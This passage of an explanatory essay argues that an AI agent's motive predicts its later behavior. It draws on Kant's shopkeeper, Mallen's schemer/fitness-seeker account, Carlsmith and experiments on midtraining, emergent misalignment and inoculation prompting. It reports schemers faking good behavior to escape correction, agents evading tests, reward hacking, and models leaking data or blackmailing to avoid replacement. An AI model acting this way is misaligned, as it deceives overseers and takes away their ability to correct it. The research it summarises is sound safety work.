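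The law and the company also treat changes of mind differently. On the traditional view, someone who has committed an attempt remains guilty even if they abandon the plan. Finn argues for a defence of withdrawal, partly because people who are already liable have less reason to stop. For the company, a withdrawal is new evidence. If the agent releases the machines early without being asked, that reservation poses no further risk, whatever the agent originally wanted.

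Some of the law's methods are still useful for prevention. *§ 27.06 Actus Reus of Criminal Attempts*, from an American treatise, describes a sliding scale on which courts intervene earlier when the threatened crime is more serious or the proof of intention is clearer. An overseer could reasonably use the same scale. The corroboration requirement is also a sensible check before the company takes an expensive step such as retiring an agent, because a suspicious passage in its written reasoning may be no more reliable than Clare's notebook.

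The closest legal precedent may be the treatment of animals. Gervais and Nay note that the law makes keepers strictly liable for animals they know to be dangerous, whether or not the animal has a guilty mind. A keeper who knows that a dog bites has to restrain it even if the dog isn't to blame, but the keeper does need to know what tends to make it bite, since a dog that guards its food calls for different precautions from one that attacks strangers.

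## Motive as a guide to what the agent will do next

On the predictive view, people who oversee an AI agent should ask about its motive so they can predict what it will do next, just as a keeper asks why a dog bites to predict when it will bite again. Its premise is that two agents that act alike today may act differently next month, and that knowing what each one wants helps to predict how. The view leaves open whether agent B's reservation was permissible and whether B deserves blame for it.

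### The honest shopkeeper

The classic example of good conduct with an unreliable motive is in Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A merchant charges everyone the same price, even a child. Kant says this does not show that the merchant acts from duty, because where there is a lot of trade, fair prices are also to his advantage. Another merchant might charge the same prices because he thinks cheating people is wrong, and nobody could tell from their receipts which merchant had which motive.

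Kant was mainly asking what gives an action moral worth, but he also predicted that someone who obeys the moral law for nonmoral reasons will often break it for the same reasons. He called such obedience "contingent and precarious". Simmons (1989), in *Kant on Moral Worth*, applies this to a shopkeeper who is honest only because overcharging would be bad for business. She may start to cheat once she has cornered the market. Her principle may have been to give the right change when she has competitors, and as long as she has them, this principle and a principle of honesty lead to the same behavior.

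The philosopher Barbara Herman developed this idea in a 1981 article. *Barbara Herman and Kant on Moral Worth* (2011), a commentary on the article, explains that the shopkeeper is honest as a means to an end, so she may not be honest in all circumstances. Herman thinks a moral motive must give people an interest in whether their actions are right, so that acting rightly is the "non-accidental effect of the agent's concern". Without that interest, the shopkeeper does the right thing only because it luckily happens to be profitable.

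Herman makes the same criticism of kinder motives. Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, retells one of Herman's examples with small changes. Someone sees an artist struggling to lift a painting outside a museum and rushes over to help. This is the right thing to do, but Herman argues that a person moved only by a desire to help would have been just as likely to help an art thief. Isserow replies that few people are so indiscriminately helpful. Someone who would gladly help a friend set up a computer would not help that friend set off a nuclear bomb. Isserow thinks the real worry is that the desire to help does not by itself rule out helping the thief.

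The same worry applies to agent A. B resembles the shopkeeper, but A is more like the helper at the museum than like a merchant who cares about honesty. A wants to finish the move on time, and that motive would give it no reason to hold back if the only way to meet the deadline were to take machines from the payroll system. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were only trying to pass a test. Herman also treats duty as a limit on what people will do for their other motives, which suggests what A is missing. An agent with a similar limit would still work toward the deadline, but only in ways its overseers had allowed.

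Whether a motive is reliable is a different question from whether it deserves praise. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) imagines a world in which an invisible hand makes the profit motive reliably produce right actions. The grocer's good conduct would still seem accidental, because his reasons have nothing to do with what makes fair prices right. Arpaly compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a great novel. Isserow discusses the opposite case, which comes from the philosopher Julia Markovits. A dog lover risks her life to save a group of strangers, but would have saved her dog instead if it had been in danger too. She still seems to deserve praise for what she did.

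Anyone relying on these people has the opposite priorities. Parents in Arpaly's imagined world could safely send a child to the grocer, but the strangers should not count on the dog lover if her dog might also need rescuing. Simmons finds a related distinction in Kant. An action has moral worth if the person does it from duty, but a person can have moral worth by being ready to do their duty, even when they have none to perform. An overseer deciding whether to give an agent more access wants to know whether it has that kind of readiness.

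### What the agents do when the move is over

The shopkeeper is honest only while she has competitors, and A and B likewise act the same only while the move needs spare capacity. The table shows this with the invented values from earlier. A's values are in thousands of dollars and B's are in arbitrary units, so values can be compared only between options for the same agent.

| Situation | A reserves | A does nothing | B reserves | B does nothing |
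|---|---|---|---|---|
| The move needs spare capacity | −2 | −5 | 10 | 0 |
| The move is finished | −2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

During the move, both agents do better by reserving machines. After the move, a reservation would cost A $2,000 and gain it nothing, so A stops reserving machines. B still wants the machines, so it reserves them again.

Real agents make mistakes, so suppose that each takes its better option 95% of the time. Both kinds of agent are then equally likely to reserve machines during the move, so a reservation still leaves the chance that this agent is like B at one in a hundred. Fifty more reservations during fifty more moves would not change that chance. They may be good evidence that the agent is competent, but they don't help show which of the two motives it has.

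A reservation after the move is much more informative. B makes one 95 times out of 100, while A makes one only 5 times out of 100, by mistake. B is 19 times as likely to make one, so by Bayes's rule the odds that the agent is like B rise from 1:99 to 19:99, or about 16 percent. If the agent doesn't reserve the machines, the chance that it is like B falls to about 1 in 1,900.

On the earlier figures, the company should allow a useful reservation only if the chance that the agent is like B is no more than about 15 percent. So after one needless reservation, it should refuse the agent's next one, even if the next move needs it and the company was right to allow an identical reservation the month before.

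### What training rewards and what it leaves open

Training might not get rid of agents like B. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The reward usually depends on what the model does, not why. The behavioral selection model, an account of AI motives by the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen, is based on this fact.

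The model starts with cognitive patterns, Mallen's term for computations inside an AI that influence its actions. For example, one pattern might make a robot reach for trash whenever it sees some. If reaching for trash earns a reward, training strengthens that pattern. A motivation is a cognitive pattern that favors actions expected to bring about a particular result. The result might be long-term power, or just a closing bracket after every opening bracket. An AI can therefore have motivations without having a single overall goal.

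Mallen predicts which motivations will survive training by tracing the effects of acting on them. When a coding agent's program passes its tests, the agent gets a reward. The reward strengthens the patterns that produced the program, so they have more influence when the company deploys the agent, meaning when it puts the agent to real use. That influence may in turn give the agent power over later events. Three types of motivation can do equally well in this process:

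- **Fitness-seekers** want to be selected by training, or want something that leads almost directly to selection, such as reward.
- **Schemers** want something that selection would make possible, such as long-term power to pursue another goal. They seek reward in order to reach deployment with their influence intact.
- **Kludges** are combinations of narrower motivations that together earn a high reward in training. For example, a kludge might want to pass tests when writing code and to flatter users when chatting.

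Suppose a faulty test accepts only a wrong answer. All three types would learn to give that answer, but they might behave differently in deployment. A fitness-seeker would probably keep doing whatever training rewards, partly because it might still be in training. A schemer, like the shopkeeper who waits until she has cornered the market, might use its new access to disable oversight or influence the training of later models. A kludge's behavior would depend on its mix of motivations, and it might behave much as it did before.

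The same bad behavior can therefore be more or less worrying depending on its motive. Many AI systems reward hack, meaning they get a high score without doing the task as intended. Mallen thinks this would be especially concerning if it came from a general desire for reward, because a more capable system with that desire would look for new ways to satisfy it. A kludge that had picked up some tricks in training would be less likely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently.

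Developers can try to distinguish the types with what Mallen calls honest tests, in which they credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. An AI that wants reward will accept, even if it knows the developers will then try to train this tendency out of it. A schemer has reason to refuse, because accepting could prevent its deployment. But a well-meaning AI would probably refuse too, so the test is better at exposing reward-seekers than schemers. If developers keep discarding the AIs that fail, they may end up favoring schemers that are good at passing.

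Mallen does not claim that training always produces one of these three types. The motives that developers intend can be at a disadvantage, because ignoring an instruction sometimes earns more reward than following it. But a model may never try the trick that would earn the most, and its earlier training on human writing also shapes what it does. Many long-term goals would lead to scheming, which makes schemers more likely, while simple habits require less reasoning than long-term plans, which favors kludges. The account largely leaves out how an AI's motives might change as it reflects on them after training.

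One reader objected that any of the three types could be safe or unsafe in deployment, so knowing the type reveals little about how well an AI will behave. A schemer might be protecting good values, and a kludge might contain nothing dangerous. The reader suggested that it may matter more whether an AI behaves consistently across training and deployment.

Mallen agreed that each type could turn out well or badly but thought that schemers were far more dangerous. A fitness-seeker will more likely than not behave in deployment much as it did in training, and its bad aims are probably more limited in scale and duration. A schemer with bad aims has reason to seek lasting power. Even a schemer with roughly good aims is worrying, because it behaves well in training partly to stop its developers from changing its values, so they may be unable to correct any mistakes in those values.

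This is a good reply if the types differ in how likely they are to cause harm, because a prediction needs only that difference. Those likelihoods are Mallen's judgments, though, not measured rates. The objection also shows that knowing the type is not enough, because the company would still want to know what a schemer was scheming for or which motivations made up a kludge.

### Situations that no one can safely test

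The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that overseers cannot see how an AI agent behaves in every situation that matters. If they could, they could ignore its motives. In some situations, an advanced AI would have a real chance of succeeding if it turned against them. The only direct way to find out whether it would is to give it the opportunity, and if it takes control, the overseers may not get a second try. They therefore have to use evidence from safe situations to predict what it would do in dangerous ones. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

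People often make predictions like this about each other. Carlsmith is confident that a best friend, Bob, would not commit murder given the chance, even if Bob has never had one. This confidence has to come from Bob's character and his behavior in other situations. It doesn't require Bob to be trustworthy in every imaginable situation. Likewise, an AI only has to behave safely in the dangerous situations it will actually face.

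The company can finish a simulated move, leave ten machines free and see whether the agent takes them. It can't safely test the agent by giving it unsupervised control of the whole network. It needs to know whether an agent that leaves ten machines alone would also leave ten thousand alone, and that depends on why it left the ten. An agent that has no use for more machines than its job requires would leave the rest alone in either case, but one that was waiting for a better opportunity would take the ten thousand.

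Carlsmith lists several reasons why such predictions are harder to make about AIs than about Bob. Testers may not be able to tell whether an AI behaved well, for instance if they cannot check whether it was honest. Some situations would be safe to test, but testers cannot create them, such as a world in which someone has cured cancer. The AI's inner workings are hard to understand, and it may be trying to mislead its testers. As AIs become more capable, fewer situations are safe to test. For example, an AI that was extremely good at manipulating people might be dangerous even to talk to.

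Deception can make a test much less informative. Suppose B suspects a test half the time when it sees free machines after a move, and then acts like A. It would reserve them 50 times out of 100 instead of 95. A needless reservation would still raise the chance that the agent is like B to about 9 percent. But an agent that left the machines alone would have about a 1 in 190 chance of being like B, ten times the chance without deception. If B recognized every test, the results would not help distinguish an agent like A from one like B.

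Even so, Carlsmith thinks studying behavior can reveal a lot. Researchers can give an AI a huge range of safe prompts at computer speed, change one detail at a time, and see how its responses change after further training. They could never study a person so thoroughly. If the agent kept spare machines in some simulations, the company could vary the price, the date and the level of supervision to see which of them affected that choice. Researchers can also vary the reason for a behavior during training while keeping the behavior fixed.

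Carlsmith also warns against assuming the worst from a single fault. An AI that learned to lie or cheat because its training rewarded it would not necessarily try to take over the world, so the company would have to find out how far the fault extended.

### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Even if the company knew exactly what the agent wanted, it might not be able to predict what the agent would do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for an observer who sees an AI's decisions and their results in one environment and can measure the utility that the AI is trying to maximize. In the proof, the AI always chooses what it expects to be best, and it is *grounded*, which means that its beliefs about the results of each decision in that environment are correct.

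An observer has to predict an AI's next decision without knowing the AI's world model, which is its picture of what causes what. Someone has changed the environment by fixing a variable at a particular value, and the AI knows about the change. Bellot and colleagues call the AI *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

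Prediction is difficult because two world models can agree about everything that happened before the change and disagree about what will happen after it. By Theorem 1, the observer can still rule out a decision, *d\**, exactly when some other decision, *d*, is better even under the most pessimistic assumption about *d* and the most optimistic assumption about *d\** that fit the data. Otherwise, the AI might choose *d\**, because at least one world model that fits the data makes it the best option.

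Utility, Y, runs from 0 to 1. In the simplest case, where the AI has no other information about the situation, the observer can rule out *d\** if and only if some *d* satisfies:

E_d[Y | z] P_d(z) − (E_d\*[Y | z] P_d\*(z) + 1 − P_d\*(z)) > 0

Here P_d(z) is how often Z had the value z in the original environment when the AI chose *d*, and E_d[Y | z] is the average utility in those cases. The formula gives *d* a utility of 0 in all the other cases and gives *d\** a utility of 1. The full theorem also allows for a context, *c*, such as a patient's age. Among the cases where the AI chose *d*, let *p* be how often *c* and z occurred together, *m* the average utility when they did, and *q* how often Z had some other value. If *p\**, *m\** and *q\** are the same quantities for *d\**, the condition becomes:

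m × p / (p + q) − (m\* × p\* + q\*) / (p\* + q\*) > 0

The paper's main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. It knows how well each works in its original patients. Two-fifths of them have blood pressure at a certain level, and for that group treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. A hospital now wants to use the AI for people taking a second drug, which sets their blood pressure at that level. The observer can't assume the AI will choose treatment 1, because the observer doesn't know how the AI expects the other three-fifths of patients to respond once the drug changes their blood pressure.

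At worst, treatment 1 would work only for the original two-fifths, a success rate of 0.4. At best, treatment 0 would work for half of that group and for everyone else, a success rate of 0.8. The AI's expected advantage from choosing treatment 1 could therefore be as low as −0.4. For treatment 0, the lower bound is −0.8, because its success rate could be as low as 0.2 while treatment 1 worked for everyone. Since both bounds are negative, the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

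Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that fit the original data equally well. In one, treatment 1 would work for 80 percent of people taking the drug and treatment 0 for 20 percent. In the other, treatment 0 would work for 80 percent and treatment 1 for only 40 percent. The AI would choose differently depending on which model it had, even though its goal in both cases is to make patients well.

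The theorem can also give a firm prediction. Suppose the data-center agent wants only a successful move. During traffic surges in training, moves succeeded 95 percent of the time if the agent reserved spare machines and 10 percent if it did not. The company now plans to create a surge deliberately. If 90 percent of the training moves had surges, reserving would succeed at least 85.5 percent of the time and not reserving at most 19 percent, so the agent will reserve. If only 20 percent had surges, those bounds become 19 and 82 percent, and the agent might do either. With these success rates, the observer can be sure of the agent's choice only if more than about 54 percent of the training moves had surges.

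This caution is reasonable because the surges in training may all have come during holiday sales. Spare machines clearly helped during those surges, but the agent could believe that they helped because of something else about the sales and would be useless in an artificial surge. Someone who knew more about the causes involved, or about the agent's view of them, could make a better prediction. Seeing the agent in several environments also helps, because fewer world models fit all the data.

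Less favorable conditions make prediction harder. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the medical AI's beliefs about the original patients to be slightly wrong, the two lower bounds fell from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI knows that something has changed but nobody specifies how, both bounds fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and the observer's data gives no information about what the AI will choose.

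These results assume that the observer knows the AI's goal, but an AI may have learned a goal that only resembles the one its developers can measure. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical AI whose own idea of health agrees with the doctors' measure in at least 90 percent of the cases where that measure indicates that a patient is well. The lower bounds are then −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's idea of health relates to the doctors' measure, both bounds are −1. An overseer therefore needs evidence about an AI's motives as well as its beliefs.

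A change in an AI's motive is easy to confuse with a change in its beliefs. Mallen describes an AI that loses reward because it refuses to write an answer directly into its code to pass a faulty test. Further training might make it want to do this, or make it believe that its developers want it to. Either change would produce the same behavior in training, but the AI with the mistaken belief should stop if the developers convince it that they don't want this.

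The company could try the same thing with an agent that reserves machines after a move. If the agent misread the migration plan and thinks the work is unfinished, it should release the machines once the company shows it that the move is complete. B already knows this, so the correction gives it no new reason to release them, though it might still do so if it thinks the company is watching.

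## Experiments that hold the behavior fixed and vary the reason

So far, the argument that motive predicts behavior has relied on the example of shopkeepers and on invented numbers for agents A and B. Testing it requires two real systems that behave alike for different reasons, and overseers cannot find such a pair just by watching. Researchers control what a language model learns from, so they can create the pair themselves. They can train two copies of a model on the same examples of behavior, give each copy a different explanation for that behavior, and compare what the copies do in situations the examples did not cover.

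### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text (pretraining) and later on a chosen set of examples (fine-tuning). In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between the two, in which the model is trained on synthetic documents about how it should behave and why. A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how it wants the model to behave.

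One experiment used two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that had been pretrained but not yet fine-tuned. One copy read documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a general preference for affordable things, and the other read documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on identical examples, such as an assistant saying that it prefers cream cheese to Brie. On other subjects, the copy that had read about affordability consistently preferred cheaper art, transport and fashion. The copy that had read about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

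Li and colleagues tested whether the cheese examples contributed anything, since a model that has read a great deal in praise of affordable things might prefer cheap paintings without them. They trained other models on the documents and some general instructions, but not the cheese examples. These models applied the values to new subjects less often than models trained on both the documents and the examples. The identical examples therefore strengthened whichever value a model had learned to associate with them, though the documents probably had some effect by themselves.

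*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) uses a choice closer to the data-center case. Its models act as dispatchers who pick one of five ships for a trade route. The researchers trained some models on texts about dispatchers who maximize profit and others on texts about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules. In all 8,192 fine-tuning examples, both aims led to the same ship. The researchers then gave the models orders for which the two aims favored different ships. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model tested, followed the charter 90 percent of the time when trained on the charter texts and maximized profit 92 percent of the time when trained on the profit texts.

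No log of the ambiguous orders would distinguish these two dispatchers, but the choice of ship on a single conflicting order would be strong evidence of which one made it. The profit dispatcher picks the charter's ship on at most 8 percent of conflicting orders, so that choice is at least 11 times as likely to come from the charter dispatcher.

However, Baines and colleagues undid the effect by replacing just 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 percent. In the replacement orders, the aims conflicted and the right answer followed the aim that the model had not read about.

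| What the model read about | Choice measured | All examples ambiguous | 2% of examples favor the other aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charter | Follows the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | Maximizes profit | 92% | 46% |

Each model had been trained on 190 million tokens (words and word fragments) about its aim, and 164 examples outweighed them. This is probably because earlier training can settle the aim when the examples are ambiguous, but a few clear examples settle it directly. A company training an agent like the one in the data center should therefore worry about even an occasional example in which taking extra machines benefited the agent, even if it also trains the agent on a long document explaining why it should not take them.

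Explanations also carried over poorly to rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. In another experiment, the examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules. Reading about the charter raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 percent, and a smaller model's from 26 to 37 percent. These gains depended partly on stories in the documents that showed AIs following those two rules, and they shrank when the researchers replaced the stories with general descriptions.

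### Reasons in safety training

A taste for cheap art is harmless, so Li and colleagues also tested their method on misalignment, in which a system knowingly acts against its developers' or users' intentions. In their test, a model that handles a company's email discovers that the company may replace it and has an opportunity to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations with no tools and no such opportunities, so the test was unlike anything in the fine-tuning, or far out of distribution.

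The documents for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why a model that knows little about its situation should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. Training on them before fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning left the rates at 48 and 14 percent.

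The advantage may not last when developers have many examples. As the researchers increased the fine-tuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, Qwen3-32B caught up without the documents, provided the examples included reasoning. Both versions then had rates near zero, so it would take a harder test to tell whether the explanations still helped.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the reasons themselves, since a document that gives reasons usually gives more detail too. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third was as long as the second but added more specific rules instead of explanations. Both longer specs led to less misalignment than the bare rules.

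Explanations had a clearer advantage against one fault, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20 percent of cases with the bare rules, 12 percent with the extra rules and 2 percent with the explanations. The figures for Qwen3-32B were 6, 2 and 0 percent. This makes sense, because someone who knows what a rule is for is less likely to read it in a way that defeats its purpose.

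In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared examples that differed in reasoning but not in choice. They used scenarios called honeypots, which give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant rejected the unethical option. In tests on similar scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, the misalignment rate fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

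The researchers then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction, for example to be transparent and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training and again kept only transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. These transcripts contained more discussion of ethics. In one, the assistant reasons that changing performance data would be falsifying records and decides to object through proper channels. Training on the best set of this kind cut the rate to about 3 percent. The results were similar when every set had 8,000 transcripts, so the difference was not due to the amount of data.

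This experiment held only the choice fixed. A transcript that discusses honesty also differs in vocabulary, tone and the alternatives it considers, and any of these might have helped. The reasoning was also an explanation the assistant gave openly, with the model's separate thinking mode turned off. The experiment is good evidence that examples with admirable explanations work better than examples without them, but weaker evidence that the explanations became the model's own reasons.

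Another of the team's datasets makes it less likely that the model was just copying the wording of good refusals. In these conversations, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant never has to resist a temptation itself. Training on 3 million tokens of this material cut the rate to about 1 percent, the same improvement as with about 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts. The most important step in making the data was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes the character Claude should have. Without this step, the rate was 19 percent.

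The model trained on advice also did better on a broader alignment test than the models trained on honeypots. Anthropic had seen a similar pattern in its products. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, and Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on honeypots, also did very well. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasons, but it does show that two models can do about equally well on one test and differ considerably elsewhere.

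Training can also get good behavior to carry over without teaching reasons separately. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model at OpenAI for traits such as truthfulness and caution in realistic conversations. These conversations made up 5 percent of the training, and a comparison model spent that 5 percent on standard tasks. The rewarded model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations and significantly worse on three, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. A version that received such rewards only in conversations about health also improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of cheating on coding tasks.

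This challenges the idea that developers must explain good behavior as well as reward it, but it isn't evidence against the importance of motive. The conversations covered many kinds of difficult situations, and a general trait such as honesty may be the simplest way to earn a reward in all of them. Grades also depended on how the model presented its answer, such as whether it admitted that it could not verify a claim. Varied examples may therefore partly substitute for an explanation by ruling out other reasons for the behavior.

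### The same insecure code for a different purpose

The experiments with Claude changed the model's answers along with its reasons. A stricter design, from research on emergent misalignment, keeps the answers word-for-word identical and changes only the request. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. Jan Betley's team reported the effect in 2025, and *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the original experiments.

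Betley's team fine-tuned models on examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a set of ordinary questions, and to 65 percent when the questions were formatted to resemble the coding tasks.

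Betley's team also built two control datasets. One paired the original requests with secure code. The other, called educational-insecure, kept the insecure code unchanged but rewrote the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as showing students what to avoid. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard questions. The team suggested that a benign purpose lets a model explain the insecure code without treating the assistant as malicious.

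This is the closest match to agents A and B among these experiments, but someone who judges acts by their effects could still object. Slipping a security hole into a stranger's program is sabotage, but writing one for a teacher who asked for it is help, because the teacher knows about the hole and will not put the code to real use. The request therefore changes the code's expected effects and what the assistant is doing, as well as the assistant's apparent motive. In a closer match, the user would make the same request with the same knowledge in both cases, and the assistant would supply the same code for different reasons.

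Dubiński and colleagues then found that the benign purpose had not entirely removed the misalignment. They repeated the training with GPT-4.1 and put the test questions inside a message like those in the educational dataset. The message said the user was preparing class materials and that the request was for legitimate purposes only. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time on average, compared with nearly zero for the standard questions. In one example, it answered an ordinary question about gender roles by saying that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording, and GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3 percent.

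They call this conditional misalignment, because the bad behavior appears only when a prompt resembles the training examples. Other common remedies also left it behind:

- **Mixing in good examples.** Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which the fifth that contained fish were poisonous. It gave no misaligned answers when they asked how to make a quick buck, but it gave them 4.3 percent of the time when they asked how to do so in the maritime industry.
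- **Adding good examples afterward.** They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. It appeared safe on the standard questions, but still gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time when the instructions resembled a coding task.

These rates are low, but with the right cue the models showed the same broad misbehavior as before, not just bad code or bad recipes. A developer who did not know what was in the training data would probably not think to test for it by asking about fish.

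### Asking for bad behavior in order to prevent it

The educational dataset resembles a technique called inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behavior to the training examples, then removes the instruction when the model is deployed. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) with math answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. A model trained on them learned both habits. When every example began with an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals.

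They used the same method against emergent misalignment, telling a model during training on insecure code that it was a malicious, evil assistant. When later tested without that instruction, the model gave far fewer misaligned answers than one trained on the code alone. They suggest that the instruction "explains away" the apparent malice in the examples, so training does less to make the model worse in general. The instruction had to be relevant, since a similar one that only described the assistant as a model that writes code had no such effect.

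In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the technique on four other problems, including code that cheats on tests and assistants that agree with whatever the user says. Asking for the bad behavior during training reduced it afterward in all four. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write any code in C#, worked much worse, so the difference between the training and testing prompts does not alone explain the improvement.

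But both teams' results could have occurred without the model learning anything about motives. Fine-tuning makes the example answers more likely. If an instruction has already made an answer likely, training has less to change, so the model's behavior without the instruction changes less. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that were better at producing a behavior before training were usually better at preventing the model from learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested.

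An experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this simpler explanation. They first taught a model to answer in Spanish when told that it was Bob. They then trained it on Spanish answers written in capitals, telling it each time that it was Bob. Telling it this worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish at preventing the model from picking up Spanish as a general habit. Being called Bob made Spanish answers less surprising without giving the model a motive for them. The technique was less reliable with a second character, Alice, who wrote in capitals.

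Inoculation prompting also leaves conditional misalignment behind. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be evil, and found that harmless-looking instructions could bring back the misalignment, including one that called the model a direct, honest assistant. In another experiment, they trained the model on answers that matched details of Hitler's life, along with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models rarely or never said they were Hitler without an instruction, but did so almost every time with the original instruction. Some also did so when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters.

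*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The prompts that most strongly bring back the suppressed behavior produce internal activity similar to what the original instruction produces. This similarity predicts a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording does.

The problem is smaller in training that resembles what large developers do. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When the training answers came from another model, the original instruction later produced misaligned answers 21.6 percent of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, the rate was 11.6 percent, and instructions that only resembled the original had no observable effect. In a related experiment, adding written reasoning to the examples cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 6.3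 to 3.1 percent. Dubiński and colleagues also report that Anthropic reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent with inoculation prompting and has begun to use it in training Claude.

### Explanations that do not take hold

An instruction in the prompt works only in training runs that the developer controls. It would be more useful to teach a model the explanation beforehand and have it last through any later training. Jose and Stastny (2026) tried this with Llama-3.3-70B in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. They then gave it programming problems whose faulty tests rewarded cheating.

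The documents had worked by the usual measures. The model spoke favorably of reward hacking, stuck to this view when challenged, and approved more of its own cheating. But once it learned to cheat, it became more broadly misaligned than models that had never read the documents. Its misalignment scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. The documents had already made it somewhat worse on one of the tests before it learned to cheat, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out. In contrast, a simple instruction saying that reward hacking was acceptable in this case prevented the broader misalignment.

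Documents did work when they taught the model a new association. In another experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views, and models that learned to cheat then adopted those views. They think it is harder to break an association a model already has, such as the one between cheating and other bad behavior. This would also explain why the cheese experiment worked so well, since most text does not strongly link cream cheese with any value.

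In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a word to try to avoid existing associations. Their documents used it to name a special mode in which AIs may behave unsafely so that researchers can study them. The team then trained a 120-billion-parameter model to give risky advice, saying each time that it was in this mode. Outside the mode, the model gave risky advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a similar model not trained on the documents. Its rate of broader misalignment was 17 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other model.

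Part of this improvement had little to do with the reason the documents gave. Documents about a mode with a harmless purpose, such as relating every question to baking, also reduced misalignment, though by less. Even without the invented word, telling the model that it was in "quarantine mode" raised the rate of risky advice to 51 percent. The method did not work consistently on a model with 30 billion parameters and had mixed results on one with 550 billion. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked at least as well overall.

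Results can differ even between versions of the same model. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) took copies of the open model OLMo 3 saved at different points in pretraining (checkpoints) and fine-tuned them on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned, while others became slightly safer. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the internal links between insecure code and other bad behavior break down and recover as pretraining goes on. The effect of a given explanation may therefore depend on what a model has already learned.

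### From training to a deployed agent

The experiments vary widely in strength, but together they support the claim that the reason attached to an act during training can change what a model does later. In the cheese and dispatcher experiments, what the model learned also fits the working definition of a motive. For example, a single concern with affordability explains choices about art, transport and fashion. The definition fits the inoculated models less well, because no single concern seems to explain why a model behaves decently until someone mentions a class or a roleplay.

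These experiments don't show that an overseer can infer a deployed agent's motive from its actions. The researchers knew the reasons because they had supplied them, while the company in the data-center case sees only the reservation and would have to infer the reason from it. The cheese examples were the same for both models, so no one could tell from them which explanation a model had learned.

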